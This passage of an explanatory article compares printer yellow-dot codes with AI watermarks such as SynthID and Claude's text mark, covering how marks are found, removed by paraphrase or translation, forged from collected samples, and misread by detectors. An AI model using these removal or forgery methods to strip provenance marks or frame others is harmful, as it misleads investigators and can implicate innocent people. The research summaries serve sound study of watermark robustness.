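Access Now wanted users to decide whether their content carried a mark, and whether the mark identified them or only the model. The EU has instead made providers responsible for marking. Anthropic is applying its text watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

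## Are hidden AI marks harder to find, remove or forge than the dots?

AI watermarks are harder to forge than printer dots, and much harder for an outsider to find in a given document. How easily they can be removed depends on the medium. Paraphrasing usually destroys a text watermark, while an image watermark survives ordinary handling but probably not every deliberate attack.

### Finding and reading the mark

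Anyone with a blue light can find the dots. The DocuColor code has no key, so EFF needed only enough sample pages to work out how to read it.

A keyed watermark can stay unreadable even when its method is public. Google DeepMind has published how SynthID-Text works, but nobody can calculate the scores of the words in Claude's text without Claude's key, however many samples they collect.

Cryptographers have a stricter standard. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a watermark as undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the watermarked model from the original, even by sending many prompts and choosing each one based on earlier answers. The definition says "feasibly" because someone with unlimited computing power could try every key. The detector must require a key because otherwise anyone could use it to tell the two models apart.

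Their scheme works only where the model's answer contains enough randomness, which they measure as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of that particular answer. If a model chooses 100 words, each time between two equally likely options, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the answer contains 100 bits of randomness. If only one answer is possible, p is 1 and the answer contains no randomness, so any watermark would visibly change it. The scheme therefore lets the model write normally until the text contains enough random bits. It then combines that text with the key to make the later choices, which look random to anyone without the key.

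The text watermarks in wide use don't meet this standard. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues devised tests that need only a model's answers to ordinary prompts. In one test, they ask the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list of four, varying the start of the sentence and, separately, the last few characters before the answer. An unmarked model may prefer one fruit, but that preference shouldn't depend much on the last few characters. A watermarked model's preference does, because those characters help determine which words the watermark favours.

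The tests cost less than $3 per model and reliably found the watermarks the team had put into open models, including SynthID-Text. They found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The Claude result is from 2024, before Anthropic introduced its text watermark. Google said at the time that it was marking text only in the Gemini app and website. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) describes these as unsuitable for sending thousands of similar prompts.

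Such a test can show that a model is watermarked, but not whether a particular memo is. Someone with a printed page can examine it for dots, while someone with a suspicious text has to ask the provider. Outsiders could still use the tests to catch a company that marks text without announcing it, but an undetectable watermark would defeat even that check. Cloudflare's *An early look at cryptographic watermarks for AI-generated content* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would be practical, though *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* demonstrates one on the image generator Stable Diffusion.

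### Masking the dots

The main study of how to defeat the dots, *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018), comes from Dresden and presents DEDA, a toolkit that extracts, decodes and masks the codes. The researchers developed it from 1,286 prints made on 141 printers from 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), and it recognises four grid patterns. DEDA can't stop a printer from adding its dots, so it masks the code with extra ones.

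A tool like this depends on knowing the patterns. But according to a 2014 conference paper on obscuring printer marks, summarised in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, some companies acknowledged the tracking in their documentation, but none had explained exactly how it worked or how much information it conveyed.

DEDA, the software that failed to read Anzuoni's DocuColor page, also found nothing on a page from a Xerox PrimeLink C9065, although its masking feature ran without trouble. If DEDA can't read a code, its user can't easily confirm that the masking dots have hidden it.

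Masking the dots doesn't make a page untraceable either. Printers also leave unintended traces, which TU Dresden attributes to mechanical imperfections and differences in construction. Richter and colleagues found that these traces usually identify only the printer's model, so they are much less precise than a serial number. The dots added for masking may also show an investigator that somebody tried to hide something.

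### Rewriting marked text

A text watermark is easier to damage because each word's score depends on nearby words. In the version of SynthID-Text that Jovanović and colleagues tested, the score depends on the four preceding words or word fragments, so changing one word can disturb its own score and the next four.

In the earlier invented example, a text of 800 words had 80 more 1s than chance would give, and z was 5.7. Suppose an editor changes a fifth of the words at random. A word keeps its score only if it and the four words before it are all unchanged, which has a chance of 0.8⁵, or 33%. The excess of 1s falls from 80 to about 26.2, and z falls to 26.2 ÷ 14.1 = 1.9. About one unmarked text in thirty would score as high, so the score would no longer support any conclusion.

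Paraphrasing changes far more than a fifth of the words. Jovanović and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf paraphrasing model on watermarked texts of about 1,000 tokens. More than 90% of attempts kept the meaning and escaped a detector set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand. Against two older watermarks, the same model succeeded only 2% and 26% of the time. Much of the difference comes from how many preceding words the watermark uses to score each word. Using more of them makes the watermark harder to forge but easier to remove.

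Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report an even higher rate for an open-source version of SynthID-Text, with 58 of 59 paraphrases of detected texts losing the mark. But those paraphrases came from only six of the 30 original texts, because the detector had missed the other 24 before anyone altered them. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger comparison by Liang and colleagues, in which moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought the detection rate for every watermark in that comparison below 30%.

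In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best paraphraser defeated SynthID only 14% of the time, and translation succeeded less often. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but the 14% figure greatly understates how often a practical detector would miss the watermark. The study counted a success only when the text's score fell below 0.5, the average for unmarked text. By that measure, even text that had never carried a watermark would pass only about half the time.

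The evidence on translation is thinner. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that translating a text into another language and back could significantly weaken the mark, as could paraphrasing and copy-paste changes. Anthropic warns that Claude's mark may not be detectable after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation, or when someone mixes the text into other writing. Anthropic hasn't given rates, and all the figures above come from tests of SynthID-Text, not of Claude's detector.

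Better designs could make AI watermarks harder to remove, but only up to a point. Golowich and Moitra (2024) set out to build undetectable watermarks that provably survive a fixed share of insertions, substitutions and deletions. Christ and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can be impossible to remove.

### Attacks on image watermarks

Image watermarks are sturdier. Google's SynthID-Image uses one neural network to add a mark to a finished picture and another to detect it. Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version against compression, geometric changes and visual effects, with the detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand. It missed fewer marks on average than the rival methods they tried. This was the developer's own test, and it mainly covered everyday changes. They write that perfect security against deliberate attacks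 is impossible and that they aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

In July 2026, a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms as screenshots, and its SynthID watermark was still detectable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This supports the claim that the watermark survives everyday changes to an image.

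Deliberate attacks have had more success. *MarkNull* (2026) tested several on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 and found that the watermark withstood one method but failed badly against more advanced ones. Google's detection code wasn't public, so the researchers asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether each altered image was marked.

Gemini was an unreliable watermark detector. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it three times about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first attributed the image to Google's AI, then called it authentic, and finally said that Google's AI had not made it. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) found that Gemini failed to detect the mark in a video if the user had first shown it an unmarked image. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), by contrast, Gemini still recognised all its own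 images after the researchers had neutralised every watermark, apparently from flaws in the pictures. So Gemini's answer doesn't establish whether an attack on the watermark worked.

A restricted detector thus makes it harder for an attacker to know when to stop. It also keeps independent researchers from measuring how often the watermark fails. In April 2026 a developer claimed to have worked out how to strip SynthID from images or insert it into others. Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* reported that Google denied this. Outsiders had no official public detector to test the claim.

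Images are now easier to check. Google fully released its image and video detector on 7 October 2026, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). Anthropic's text detector is still in private preview. One possible compromise is *VOW* (2026), a scheme that lets people verify that a text detection result matches a key the provider has committed to. This would stop a provider from quietly changing keys to get the answer it wanted, but it wouldn't stop someone from removing a mark by rewriting the text.

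Removing an image watermark may leave other evidence behind. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) trains separate detectors to recognise the traces of six removal methods, and argues that a removal method should have to evade this kind of detection too. An attempt to hide a picture's origin could attract attention, as with the extra yellow dots.

### Forgeries and false matches

Nothing in the DocuColor code prevents forgery. Anyone who knows the layout can compose a valid pattern, including the error check, for any serial number and time. DEDA can also print patterns the user chooses. Anzuoni presents this feature as a way to exchange secret messages, but it could also put another printer's serial number on a page. Investigators who trusted the number would look for the wrong machine, and its owner might struggle to prove that it hadn't printed the document.

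To forge a keyed text watermark, an attacker has to learn its effects from examples. A team at ETH Zurich collected large amounts of marked text and estimated which words the watermark favoured. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports that about 80% of the team's forgeries succeeded against earlier watermarks. When the team tried the same attack on SynthID-Text, only 4% of the forgeries were well written and also fooled the detector. Tripling the number of queries to 90,000 raised the rate to 15%.

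A forger can make many attempts, so 15% is still a real risk. But without access to the detector, the forger can't tell which attempts worked, so in this case keeping the detector private protects innocent people. The forgeries also contain statistical traces of their own, which Jovanović and colleagues could use to detect them when they had enough text.

A mark may mislead without being forged, since Claude's translation of another person's essay carries a genuine one. Anthropic therefore says that a match is "not fully conclusive" and shows only that Claude may have processed the text. Tamim and Khan add that a model trained on another model's watermarked output may inherit traces of the mark.

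Detectors also make mistakes when no one is trying to fool them. In Tamim and Khan's test, the SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased texts that people had originally written, or 5.4%, and caught only 20% of the unaltered AI texts. If a school checked 1,000 essays, half of them written by AI, a detector with those error rates would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 27, so about a fifth of the accused students would be innocent. A well-calibrated detector should do much better, but outsiders need access to confirm that.

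Christ and colleagues argue that no false accusation is acceptable. Their scheme guarantees that text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of matching the watermark. This protects a student from an accidental match, but not from a forger or from a classmate who runs the student's essay through the watermarked model. Courts would face the same problem. Tamim and Khan judged three text watermarks against the five factors that US federal courts use to assess scientific evidence, and none met more than two.

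Image checks have produced disputed matches too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Such a result could make a politician who shared a real photograph appear dishonest.

The harm also depends on what the mark encodes. If it only labels output as AI-generated, a false match can lead to an accusation of using AI, which may be serious for a student or a journalist. A forged serial number or request number could link a particular person to a document they had never seen.

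### Content with no mark

A few companies made the engines for most colour laser printers, so agreements with a small group of manufacturers could cover most of the market. Richter and colleagues describe the dots as present in nearly all modern colour laser printers. AI companies are also moving towards shared marks. SynthID now covers tools from Google, OpenAI and the South Korean company Kakao, according to Maldita.es' *SynthID* (2026).

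Open-weight models are a much larger gap. Anyone can download them, and users who run them on their own computers control the software that turns the model's calculations into words or pictures, so they can leave the watermark out. Google's detector cannot identify the output of most open-source models (Voss, 2026, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*). Provider logs don't fill the gap either, because nobody can keep a complete record of what such models produce (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024, *SoK*).

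Even a participating company's output may lack the mark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted online while the company was introducing the SynthID watermark. OpenAI's checker found the watermark in 36 of them and in none of the non-AI images tested. A match was therefore informative, but a missing mark did not prove that an image was authentic, because the checker found no mark in the other 164 AI images.

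The same is true of printed pages, as one of the Pokémon collectors recognised when they found a card without dots. *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) warns that AI marks could create false confidence in whatever appears genuine, a danger that grows if the public comes to expect a mark on every fake.

People who know about a mark and want to avoid it can choose another printer or another model. Those who don't know, or don't bother, are the most likely to be caught, including whoever made the McConnell image with a marked tool. In TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, the computer scientist Tom Goldstein accepts that sophisticated actors will always evade detection, but considers watermarks worthwhile for catching less sophisticated fakes. Soheil Feizi, another researcher quoted there, doubts that even this justifies the effort and suggests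 that people may have to get used to AI images they can't reliably identify.
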